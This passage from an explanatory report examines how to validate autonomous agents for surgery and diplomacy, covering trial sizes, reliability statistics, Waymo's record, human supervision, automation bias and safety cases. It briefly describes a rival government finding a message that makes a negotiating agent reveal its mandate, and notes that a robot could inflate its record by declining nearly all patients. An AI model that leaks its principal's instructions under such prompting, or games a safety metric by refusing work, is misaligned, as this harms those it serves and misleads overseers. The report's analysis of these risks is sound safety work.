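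A comparison with past operations can also mislead, since the robot's patients may be healthier than the surgeons' patients were. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning patients to the robot or a surgeon by chance. Suppose researchers want to exclude a doubling of the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.6%. The number of patients in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.003² ≈ 4,100

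The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a robot whose injury rate is really double the surgeons', and the 0.842 gives a robot that matches the surgeons an 80% chance of passing. The 0.003 in the denominator is the increase the researchers want to exclude. The trial would need about 8,200 patients in all, and each arm would probably have only about 12 injuries. Excluding a 50% increase would halve the margin and so require four times as many patients.

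American surgeons remove hundreds of thousands of gallbladders a year, so trials of this size would be expensive but possible. But a low average injury rate could still hide a much higher rate in some patients. If 10% of patients had unusual anatomy, as in the gallbladder team's pig organs, 1,000 operations would include about 100 of them. Even if none of those 100 were injured, the true injury rate for that group could be as high as 3%, ten times the surgeons' average.

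### Where testing alone runs out

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where the required failure rates are much lower. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

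Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Programmers usually repair faults as they find them, so testers can try to predict a program's future failure rate from its past improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

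Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, should put the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. By the same reasoning, a surgical robot that has done 1,000 operations without injuring anyone has a 50% chance of injuring someone in the next 1,000.

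*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much testing driverless cars would need, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

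*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a fair objection for small counts, but it does not affect the 275 million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures. The 8.8 billion-mile figure does use the bell curve, but 96 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well.

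Surgery has a much less demanding standard than aviation. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example of work in which people fail so often that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If a gallbladder operation takes about an hour, an injury rate of 0.3% per operation is about three million times the hourly rate allowed for catastrophic failures in aircraft. But the same software may run in hundreds of hospitals, and a trial that treats patients as independent cannot rule out a fault that affects all those hospitals on the same day, which would be far worse than a single injury.

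When testing cannot support a claim about a system's reliability, engineers can design the surroundings so that safety does not depend on that claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate protection for the remaining risk. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a universal numerical limit on what a developer can demonstrate. That depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for tests.

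### Getting more from fewer operations

A developer can begin with a few low-risk patients and a surgeon ready to take over, then widen the robot's use as long as the results stay good. This limits the harm done during testing, though it does not reduce the 1,000 operations needed. A robot that injures 1% of patients has a 95% chance of injuring someone within the first 300 operations, and the hospital can stop when that happens. Takeovers that prevented an injury should count against the robot, because otherwise the recorded injury rate will reflect the robot and the surgeon together.

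Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face looser requirements early in their use. They considered this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding. Kalra and Paddock likewise called for regulation that could change as evidence came in.

Evidence from earlier products is of limited help. If a company's development method has produced *n* safe products out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe robots, the sixth has an 86% chance of being safe, assuming it resembles the others. Long records of reliability can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

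An expert's confidence must be very high to support a strong safety claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will continue to play a part in them. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a robot fails at most once in 1,000 operations, but has no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the overall chance of failure in an operation could be as high as 1.1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's 1% of doubt.

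Near misses provide data faster than injuries because they are more frequent. The gallbladder robot made about six corrections per operation, or about 48 in its eight successful operations. Developers could record how often an instrument approached the wrong duct and whether updates made this less common. But to estimate an injury rate from near misses, they would need to know what fraction lead to injury, which may differ between robots and surgeons.

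Near misses also tend to come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode. Once they allowed for clustering, the apparent decline in Waymo's rate was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found that adjusting the counts for mileage changed how the companies ranked.

Testers can simulate thousands of operations cheaply and concentrate on the dangerous ones. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate tests: running more cases, corrupting the inputs, and making the surroundings harsher. Testers then need to weight the results by how often these conditions occur in real operations. For example, if a robot injures 2% of simulated patients with unusual anatomy, and 10% of real patients have such anatomy, this group adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall injury rate.

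Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulator resembles reality and whether the program that scores the results is correct. The design the Seoul team chose had violations in 19% of simulated trials but none on the cadaver. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference is reason enough not to assume that a violation rate measured in simulation will hold in reality.

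### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-known record of a machine doing a dangerous job without a human at the controls. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. That is about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

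The distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the national rate. Their calculation assumed a record with no deaths, but Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common, and Kalra and Paddock had expected a few million miles to be enough to assess them. Waymo collected its evidence while running and expanding a service, as in staged exposure.

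The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. According to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the institute found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported but does not contradict it, because the study covered an earlier period and included crashes without injuries.

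Jacobs also describes several caveats. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low speeds make crashes less severe. The average human driver is a lenient standard because the average includes drunk or tired drivers. Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Its own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early result did not predict its later record.

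Other critics question measuring safety per mile. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. The totals are weak evidence against Waymo, since human drivers still cause most crashes. But robotaxis could increase injuries if they replace bus journeys or encourage extra trips, even if each mile is safer. Similarly, a robot that made surgery easier to offer could lower the injury rate per operation but increase the number of injured patients, if hospitals began operating on people who would have done well without surgery.

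Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* describes Waymo cars in Texas that ignored the stop signs on school buses while children were getting off. Waymo recalled the software to fix the fault. A hospital that counted only injuries could overlook a robot that repeatedly came close to the wrong duct.

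### What a software update does to the evidence

A test result applies to the version the developer tested. Pan and colleagues state that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. If a surgical robot completed 500 operations without injury between updates, that version's record alone could not show that its injury rate was below 0.6%.

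An update meant to make a system safer can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make a program. The only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program afterward for a long time without a failure. Repairs also help less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent errors show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

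Retraining a learned policy can be riskier than fixing a line of code because it may change the robot's behaviour in situations the developer did not intend to affect. The Seoul team retrained its policy after the cadaver test, so the clean result in that test was stronger evidence for the design and equipment than for the policy that later operated on live rabbits.

Waymo's mileage also spans years of software changes, so it is better evidence about how the company develops and releases software than about the version now on the road. Developers of surgical robots could build a similar record by running the same difficult tests on each update and releasing it to a few hospitals first. A later section covers the rules on software changes.

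### The missing denominator in diplomacy

Measuring a failure rate requires comparable trials, and diplomacy has few. Ceasefires differ from war to war in their parties, their history and what each side can enforce. To show that an agent seriously mishandles fewer than 1% of negotiations, a ministry would need about 300 comparable negotiations without a serious failure, which would take 30 years at ten a year. Nobody has measured how often diplomats make serious mistakes, so there is no known human rate for the agent to match.

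Counting messages instead of negotiations would give a larger sample, but messages in the same talks are not independent, because a misunderstanding in the first may affect every later one. Reports of diplomatic blunders are not much help in estimating the failure rate, since nobody counts the successful exchanges and governments keep many failures secret.

Failures in diplomacy are also harder to identify than a surgical injury such as a cut bile duct, because one minister may call a concession a blunder while another thinks it was necessary for peace. This limits how much fast testing can help. Butler and Finelli were pessimistic about proving very high reliability through testing, but they made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, showing aviation-level reliability would take only 16 days.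 A negotiating agent may send just a few messages a day, so developers could put it through years of simulated talks overnight, but they have no automatic way to judge whether each message was right.

Even where people eventually agree on the outcome, it may take years to appear. A badly drafted inspection clause may do no harm until a government exploits it. By then the ministry will probably have replaced the agent that drafted it, so the lesson will apply to software the ministry no longer uses.

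Opponents undermine the calculation most directly, because the formula assumes that future trials are drawn from the same population as past ones. That is roughly true of anatomy, but a rival government can study an agent's habits and look for a message that makes it reveal its mandate, as one competitor did in the MIT negotiation contest. If the government finds such a message, it can use it every time. An agent that had completed 300 negotiations without a failure could then fail in all of the next ten, with no warning in its earlier record.

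A ministry could still count cases and measure losses in routine, repeated work such as embassy procurement. This is hardest to do for the talks where a failure would matter most.

### What could stand in for a failure rate

Breaches of mandate are the easiest substitute to count. A ministry could record every offer that exceeded the agent's authority and every disclosure of something it was told to keep secret. If an agent sent 3,000 independent messages without a breach, its breach rate would probably be below 0.1% per message. A 50-message negotiation could still have up to a 5% chance of at least one breach. An agent could also score perfectly on this measure while accepting a terrible deal within its mandate or faithfully carrying out a foolish mandate.

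Blind expert review can assess the quality of the deal. Experienced diplomats would mark the serious errors in transcripts from agents and human negotiators, without knowing which were which. This would also provide the missing error rate for humans. But reviewers would miss some serious errors. If they caught only 70% of them, 300 transcripts without a flagged error would leave a rate of up to 1.4% possible, compared with 1% for perfect reviewers. They may also recognise the agents by their style, as players of Diplomacy usually recognised Cicero by the end of a game. And they might all share a mistaken view of what the other side would have accepted, since the transcripts don't show how it would have responded to other offers.

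A ministry could also ask the agent to predict the other side's next move before each round, then check the predictions against what happened. The outcomes would be clear within days or weeks, so the ministry could collect hundreds of predictions, and a sudden drop in accuracy might be a sign that the other side had changed its approach. But prediction is only part of a negotiator's job, and an agent could correctly predict that the other delegation would walk out and still have made the offer that caused it to leave.

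## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Because testing can leave much doubt about rare failures, most plans for high-stakes agents include a person who watches and can step in. In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) expect surgeons to move from performing operations to supervising them, and want surgeons trained to recognise a robot's errors and take over. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts the same shift but warns that people in the operating room may no longer be sure who is in charge when a decision comes from an AI model.

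To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice the error, understand the situation, decide what to do, take control and repair any damage. The time available for each step varies a great deal:

| Step | Time in surgery | Time in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A second or two before a clip closes or a blade cuts | Hours for a draft; none for a live statement, which the other side hears at the same moment |
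| Understand | Seconds if blood is filling the view; minutes if the robot can hold still | Hours to compare a draft with the mandate; seconds in live talks |
| Decide | Seconds during heavy bleeding; minutes at a planned stop | Hours for a draft, enough to consult the capital; seconds in live talks, where silence may pass for agreement |
| Take control | Seconds if an artery is bleeding, though detaching the robot can take 20 to 40 | Hours for a draft, which the official can simply not send; seconds to interrupt a live statement |
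| Repair | Minutes for a bleeding vessel; a wrong clip may come off if someone spots it before the cut, but a cut bile duct may need major surgery | Minutes to correct a draft; no correction makes the other side forget a disclosure |

A supervisor who gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right only 59% of the time. If a robot would otherwise injure the bile duct in 1% of operations, this supervisor would bring the rate down to about 0.4%, still above the 0.3% assumed earlier for surgeons.

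Taking control can be slow even when everyone knows something is wrong. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* timed teams in simulated cardiac arrests. Detaching the da Vinci took 21 seconds on average, and detaching another robot took 41. Over three rounds of practice, the time before teams began chest compressions fell from 58 seconds to 32. In simulations described in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, training cut the time to switch to open surgery by 55%, and many of the errors came from doing steps in the wrong order.

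*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports that surgeons abandon the robot in about 1% of robotic operations, and it found no widely adopted protocol for detaching the robot in an emergency. The surgeons in those operations had been controlling the instruments, so they already knew what the instruments were doing. A supervisor who had only been watching would probably need longer to take over.

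### When the supervisor sees the same wrong picture

When surgeons cut the wrong bile duct, it is usually because it looks like the right one. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* cites an analysis of 252 injuries that attributed them mainly to visual illusion rather than to poor skill, knowledge or judgement. Even surgeons who saw something irregular often did not change course. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims, reports that in many cases the surgeon did not recognise the problem during the operation.

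A supervisor who watches through the robot's endoscope could fall for the same illusion. Both would then make the same mistake, like two AI agents built on the same model. Software that labels the anatomy would not solve this by itself, because most of it works from the same flat video. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes that such labels cannot rule out a duct outside the view. An X-ray of the bile ducts, taken with dye during the operation, would be a more independent check.

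In a negotiation, too, a supervisor can share the agent's mistake. If the agent misreads the other side's position and also writes the summary its supervisor relies on, its proposed reply will make sense to the supervisor. The supervisor therefore needs to read at least some of the original messages.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

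| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment used a simulated system that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital. A more accurate system would give fewer wrong suggestions, but its users might check its suggestions less carefully.

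Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice offered to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

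People sometimes accept AI advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this with research on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and more on their own judgement. Expertise may explain the difference, since the dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such studies, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

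Fear of blame could make the bias worse. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker of Brunel University describes an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong. That expert has to defend the decision, so agreeing with the system may seem safer. An official who rejects a model's advice just before talks collapse could be in the same position.

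These trials are more like advisory work in a ministry than like robotic surgery. In the trials and in a ministry, a person reads fluent written advice and has time to question it, but a surgeon supervising a robot must often judge a movement that has already begun.

### Whether a human and a machine do better together

Besides automation bias, supervision can fail when a person overrules a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

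Combining people with AI usually improved on the people's performance when they were better than the AI alone, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content, which suggests that people may add more to a draft treaty by working on the text than by approving or rejecting it.

Because the experiments measured typical performance, they do not show that a hospital should remove the supervisor once its robot outperforms the average surgeon. A supervisor who makes routine cases slightly worse may be worth keeping if they prevent one catastrophic cut in 1,000 operations. But the supervisor should step in rarely, and only for errors that a person can recognise better than the robot can.

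### Whether supervisors lose the skill to take over

A surgeon who seldom operates may lose the skills needed in an emergency. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' unaided work changed at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

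Once the software was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done with the software off. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later group. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years of practice.

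The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

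The study also found that even with the software on, doctors detected adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. This result is hard to interpret. Doctors might have become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the software. Replying to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

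Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using similar software. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
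|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A fall as large as the Polish one, to 0.69, is therefore unlikely on this measure. The doctors could still have become worse at finding smaller growths, which the measure excludes. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in unaided detection.

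This software now looks unlikely to cause a large, rapid loss of skill. Surgery could be different, because a doctor using the software still steers the camera and searches the bowel, while a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would do none of the manual work. The Polish and Japanese doctors also kept working without the software part of the time. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his colleagues mention airline pilots, whose manual flying suffered when they relied heavily on automation.

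Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. A hospital could require supervising surgeons to do a certain number of operations by hand each year. If the robot were safer than the surgeons, though, those operations would put patients at greater risk to keep the surgeons in practice. Simulators would avoid some of that risk. Diplomats could practise with less risk by writing their own assessment before they read the agent's.

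### Stops and signals of doubt

The Seoul robot needed the operator's permission before it could switch on the electric current. In gallbladder surgery, the best point for such a stop is after the robot has placed its clips and before it cuts, because the surgeon would have no time to intervene once the blade moved.

Pausing for approval does little good if the surgeon approves every request out of habit. A robot that asked permission for each of 17 steps would probably get less careful answers than one that asked only before its two cuts. The surgeon could also name the tube before seeing the robot's label, which would make it harder to agree without looking. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying such "cognitive forcing" techniques as a remedy for over-reliance.

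An agent that flags uncertain outputs can direct the supervisor's attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

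The ratings came from three other language models, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. This may matter because agents are still poor at recognizing their own wrong answers. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it could not show which helped. A supervisor who learns to trust a green light may miss the errors that all four models share.

### Whether surgery has a safe state

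When a supervisor intervenes, the agent needs a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without causing further harm. A driverless car can often pull over. A surgical robot can stop fairly safely before the first cut, or while it holds tissue gently, but if it stops with an artery half cut, the patient may bleed to death. Even if the robot stops safely, the patient is still under anaesthesia and needs someone to finish the operation.

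When a gallbladder is difficult to remove, surgeons can switch to open surgery, or remove only part of the organ and stay away from the ducts. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports 45 switches to open surgery, 38 for difficult anatomy and only two for a bile duct injury. So in most of these cases, the surgeons switched before they had caused such an injury. A robot would have to recognise the difficulty just as early.

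The safe state therefore changes from one step to the next, and developers would need to define it for each. Where no safe stop exists, the robot should not begin the step unless a surgeon is ready to finish it and able to operate without the robot. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, describes training and checklists that made teams more consistent when they had to switch to open chest surgery. A hospital that used robots because it had no such team would have nobody to make that switch.

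Negotiators can usually delay a decision more easily than surgeons, because they can say they need to consult their capital. An AI agent could do the same whenever a proposal falls outside its mandate. But delay is riskier on the last night of a ceasefire, when fighting may resume if the agent doesn't answer.

### How many agents one person can watch

Autonomous agents would save more labour if one person could supervise several of them, but several may need help at once. Suppose each agent needs its supervisor 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one agent calls for help, the chance that at least one other also needs it is 5% with two agents, 19% with five and 37% with ten. A faulty software update could be much worse because it might make them all fail at once.

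During bleeding or just before a cut, even a 5% chance that the surgeon is busy elsewhere seems hard to justify. A hospital could let one surgeon watch two robots during low-risk stages and require the second robot to wait before any irreversible step. No hospital has yet used autonomous soft-tissue robots in a way that would show how many one surgeon can safely supervise.

In diplomacy, drafts can wait in a queue, so what a supervisor can catch is limited mainly by reading time. If 20 agents each write ten messages a day and a proper check takes five minutes, one official would need nearly 17 hours a day to check them all. The official would have to skim most of them, which would make automation bias more likely. A ministry could base the number of agents on how many messages its staff can check properly, and assign a separate supervisor to each live conversation.

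### Review before ratification

Treaties have a safeguard that surgery lacks. Many states require parliament to approve a negotiated treaty before the government can make it binding by ratifying it. Lawyers and legislators may therefore have months to find an ambiguous inspection clause or an unauthorised concession before it takes effect. A surgeon who finds a mistaken cut when reviewing it afterwards can only try to repair it.

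By that stage, though, legislators usually have to accept or reject the whole text, because the other governments have already agreed to it. Similarly, the surgeon supervising a level 4 robot can veto a plan but not revise it. Some treaties let a state exclude particular provisions, but a bargain may depend on the provision that a parliament dislikes. Rejection can also damage the government's credibility or restart a conflict, so legislators may approve a text they would not have chosen.

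Legislatures sometimes refuse to ratify treaties. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920, and the United States never joined the League of Nations. A veto is therefore a safeguard, but better suited to stopping a disastrous treaty than to correcting the many smaller mistakes an agent might make.

Review of the text also misses harm done during the talks. If an agent reveals that its government would accept a lower price, the treaty may record the lower price but not the disclosure. Reviewers would need the agent's messages as well as the final text. They would also have more influence if they examined each article during the talks, when negotiators could reopen one clause without risking the whole agreement.

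## How a high-stakes agent would be approved

Before a hospital lets a robot operate on its own, someone other than the maker has to judge whether the testing, design and supervision together make it safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that judgement in three parts: a claim about what is safe, for whom and under what conditions; evidence, including test results, design documents and records of use; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. If software labelled the ducts correctly in 300 recorded operations, for example, the argument has to include reasons to expect that next year's patients, cameras and surgeons will resemble those in the recordings.

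Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases. Medicine uses them less, although the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body at a controlled rate. Two British projects have adapted the method to machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable arguments for a learned sensor, a monitor for a learned system, and changes to the system over time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for gathering the evidence as developers build the system.

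### A safety case for cutting the cystic duct

A robot might be designed only to put three clips on the cystic duct and cut between them. Its maker might claim that it injures the main bile duct in no more than 0.3% of cases when used on adults having a planned keyhole operation for gallstones, after a surgeon has exposed the cystic duct.

The operating domain has to consist of conditions that somebody can check in time. Before the operation, the hospital can rule out an acutely inflamed gallbladder or earlier surgery in the area, but unusual ducts may be found only during the dissection. Surgeons already use the "critical view of safety" as a check at that stage. They clear the fat and connective tissue around the ducts, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only two tubes enter the gallbladder. The robot could start once the surgeon had confirmed all three,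 and otherwise the surgeon would finish by hand. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, recommends that every automated function declare its operating domain, failure modes, handover plan and accountable supervisor.

The main hazards are that the robot cuts the wrong tube, leaves a clip partly open so that bile leaks, tears the artery next to the duct, or stops halfway through a cut. The maker then needs a sub-claim for each part of the system that prevents these:

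| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the software identifies the cystic duct or declines to label it | Recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data, with X-rays to confirm which duct is which | All the hospitals used the same model of endoscope |
| Action: the clips close fully and the scissors cut between them | Bench tests, operations on live animals, then supervised operations on patients | The clips hold on healthy pig ducts but slip off a thick, scarred human one |
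| Fallback: the robot can stop safely before the cut, and the surgeon can finish | Timed drills in which staff remove the robot at each step | The staff knew when each drill would happen |
| Monitoring: a separate program blocks the cut if conditions leave the operating domain | Tests with blood, smoke and deliberately wrong labels | The monitor learned from the same recordings as the perception software |

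The sub-claims must also support the overall claim when combined. Suppose that the perception software picks the wrong tube in 1% of patients, and that the surgeon, who must approve the cut, catches 80% of these errors. The robot then cuts the wrong tube in 0.2% of patients, which leaves 0.1 percentage points of the claimed 0.3% limit for all other injuries to the bile duct. But the 80% may come from tests in which the labels were obviously wrong. If the visual illusion that causes the software's error also misleads the surgeon, who then catches only 40%, the rate rises to 0.6% and the claim fails, even though the maker reported every test result accurately.

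An X-ray of the ducts before the cut could make the claim true. If it revealed 90% of the remaining errors, the rate would fall to 0.06%. But surgeons usually make a small opening in the duct to inject the dye, so the X-ray itself does some harm if they have the wrong duct.

Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that safety cases for autonomous systems need a systematic search for defeaters, including building counter-cases. One reason is that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people, an official review found that those who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A maker could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue against approval.

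*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists the usual kinds of support for a safety claim: conformance to standards, a good record in use, field tests, simulation and formal proof. Each has gaps when applied to the duct robot. A software update makes the robot's past record weaker evidence, a simulator may leave out scarred tissue, and nobody can define "the cystic duct" formally and precisely enough to prove that software will recognise it.

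The maker also has to define failure. Pan and colleagues treat a reliability claim as meaningless without a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence. They would count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks for human review. That is sensible for a robot that declines to operate when a duct is ambiguous. But a robot could earn a perfect record by declining nearly all patients, so the maker should report how many it turned away.

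### What the technical standards add

A maker would not have to invent all of this. Five existing documents cover parts of the work:

| Document | What it contributes | Where it stops short |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (risk management for medical devices) | The maker lists hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks, and keeps checking after sale | It sets no acceptable level of risk, and the likelihood that a learned policy fails in an unfamiliar patient is hard to estimate |
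| IEC 62304 (medical software) | The maker traces each requirement through the design to a test and controls every change | No part of a trained network corresponds to the requirement "do not cut the common bile duct" |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (autonomy in medical equipment) | The designer describes who generates, selects, executes and monitors | It is guidance, with no pass mark |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (surgical robots) | The maker controls hazards from the equipment, such as unintended movement | An arm can move exactly as commanded when the command itself is wrong |
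| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | The developer presents a safety case that covers machine learning, and tracks safety indicators in use | Its authors wrote it mainly for driverless vehicles, and it sets no acceptable failure rate |

IEC 62304 suits learned systems well in one respect. When makers assign software to a safety class, they must assume that it will fail, and they can justify a lower class only through protection outside the software. By this logic, a maker does not have to prove that the policy almost never chooses the wrong tube, as long as the scissors physically cannot close until the surgeon presses a pedal. The safety claim then depends mostly on the surgeon's judgement, with all the weaknesses of human supervision.

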